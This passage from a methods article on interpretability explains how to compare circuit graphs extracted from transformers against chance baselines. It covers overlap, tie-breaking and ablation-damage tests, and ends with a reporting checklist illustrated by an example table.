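By this standard, even an index of 0.33 is far above chance for the small circuits of Méloux and colleagues. But uniformly random edges are an easy baseline to beat. Li and Subramani found that some components score highly on almost any task, so two graphs can overlap heavily without sharing anything specific to the behaviour. A stricter baseline would use random edges sampled in proportion to their scores, or matched to the graph's edges by layer and type.

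The choice of baseline mattered for Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They then compared the circuits of an ordinary version of the model with those of a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. They compared models instead of prompts, but the same problems arise in any comparison of two graphs.

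Sheng and Fu sorted each circuit's edges into groups by layer and type, then calculated the overlap between the two models' ten highest-scoring groups. The average Jaccard index was 0.163 on proofs that both models got right. Groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores gave 0.155, and the difference was not statistically significant. On near misses, the figures were 0.142 and 0.137. Comparisons at other levels of sparsity did exceed the random average on correct proofs, so this result does not hold for every pair of models.

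Chance can also explain a high overlap. When the researchers repeated the extraction on a single model, the top ten groups had an index of 0.78 to 0.80, close to the standard that Méloux and colleagues propose. For the sparse model, however, random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Chance overlap can be this high when there are few groups to choose from. For example, two random sets of ten drawn from a pool of twelve have an average index of 0.72. A fixed standard such as 0.8 is therefore meaningful only when the chance index is much lower.

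Sheng and Fu also compared attention heads, and found that most of the apparent overlap between the two models came from how the program broke ties. On correct proofs, the ten heads with the most connections had an index of 0.67 across the models. Many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the program picked whichever came first in its list. Since the list was the same for both models, it tended to pick the same heads from both. Breaking ties at random reduced the index to 0.03.

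Ties are common when researchers combine graphs by voting, because an edge's selection frequency over *n* prompts can take only *n* + 1 values. Edges *c* and *d* are tied at three prompts out of six. A program that selects the three most frequent edges would return *a*, *b* and whichever of *c* and *d* it lists first, on every run. To guard against this, researchers can break ties at random several times, or include all tied edges or none.

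*Beyond Patching* uses a matched baseline for a different kind of comparison. It represents each component's role in a task as a set of directions and measures how closely the directions for two tasks align. Sets with more directions align more closely by chance, so the method draws random sets of the same sizes and counts an alignment as significant only if it exceeds 95% of the alignments from the random sets.

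Sheng and Fu found that the share of nodes in a circuit changed by no more than 2.4 percentage points between repeated extractions, or between two ways of representing attention heads. They point out that this similarity in size doesn't establish that the procedure selected the same components.

### Damage by chance

Overlap concerns only which edges are in the graph. The last test asks whether removing them harms the behaviour more than removing others would, as Li and Subramani's measure of necessity did. With many random graphs for comparison, the procedure is:

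1. Remove the graph's edges or nodes and measure the drop in performance.
2. Draw *R* random graphs with the same number of edges or nodes from each layer and of each type, and remove each in turn.
3. Count how many random graphs do at least as much damage, add 1, and divide by *R* + 1.

The result is a *p*-value, the probability of seeing at least this much damage if the graph were another random draw. The lowest possible value is 0.05 with 19 random graphs and 0.01 with 99. A graph fails this test if removing it does no more damage than removing most of the random graphs, no matter how stable it is.

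Sheng and Fu used random controls with a second scoring method, which measured the importance of individual weights on nine proof tasks in two models. Removing the highest-ranked weights increased the loss by more than the average random control in 16 of 18 cases. The highest-ranked weights of the two models did not overlap, and their top ten heads overlapped no more than expected by chance. This low overlap was no reason to dismiss either set of weights, because each mattered in its own model.

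If a combined graph includes most of the model's components of one type, as Li and Subramani's did with MLP blocks, a fair control requires smaller units or a smaller graph.

Removing a task's components should also damage that task specifically, and an average can hide cases where it doesn't, as it can with faithfulness. In another experiment, Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the sparse model's circuits for multi-step proofs but not in the matching single-rule circuits. Accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. On the five multi-step tasks, it fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, so the damage ranged from severe to slight. When they compared smaller subsets of these components with matched controls, the selectivity of the damage also varied by task.

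### What to report with the graph

Most of these checks use quantities that a researcher has already computed, and readers cannot reconstruct them from a list of edges. Sheng and Fu recommend stating the extraction rule, pruning threshold, scoring and tie-breaking rules, random baseline, and level at which graphs are compared. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error under the bootstrap. For a graph that combines many prompts, a full report would include:

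- how edges were matched and scored, including the metric and the corrupted prompts;
- the combination rule, and whether it drops signs before or after averaging;
- the cutoff, how the researcher chose it, and how the program broke ties;
- the number of prompts and templates, and how many prompts came from each template;
- each edge's selection frequency and the spread of its scores;
- the average Jaccard index under resampling, with its chance level;
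- faithfulness on new prompts, both from the averages and prompt by prompt;
- the worst prompts, printed in full, with their gaps;
- the damage from removing the graph, compared with matched random graphs.

The edge-level items fit in one table, which should also cover edges that narrowly missed the cutoff. For the example it would be:

| Edge | In the graph | Mean score | Standard deviation | Share of single-prompt graphs | Share of resampled graphs |
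|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | 0.85 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| *b* | no | 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 22% |
| *c* | yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 66% |
| *d* | yes | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% | 66% |
| *e* | yes | 0.5 | 1.12 | 17% | 67% |
| *f* | no | 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The share of single-prompt graphs that contain an edge shows how many prompts use it, while the share of resampled graphs that contain it shows how reliably the combination rule selects it. A large gap between the two shares in either direction, as for *b* and *e*, is a reason to look at the edge's scores prompt by prompt.
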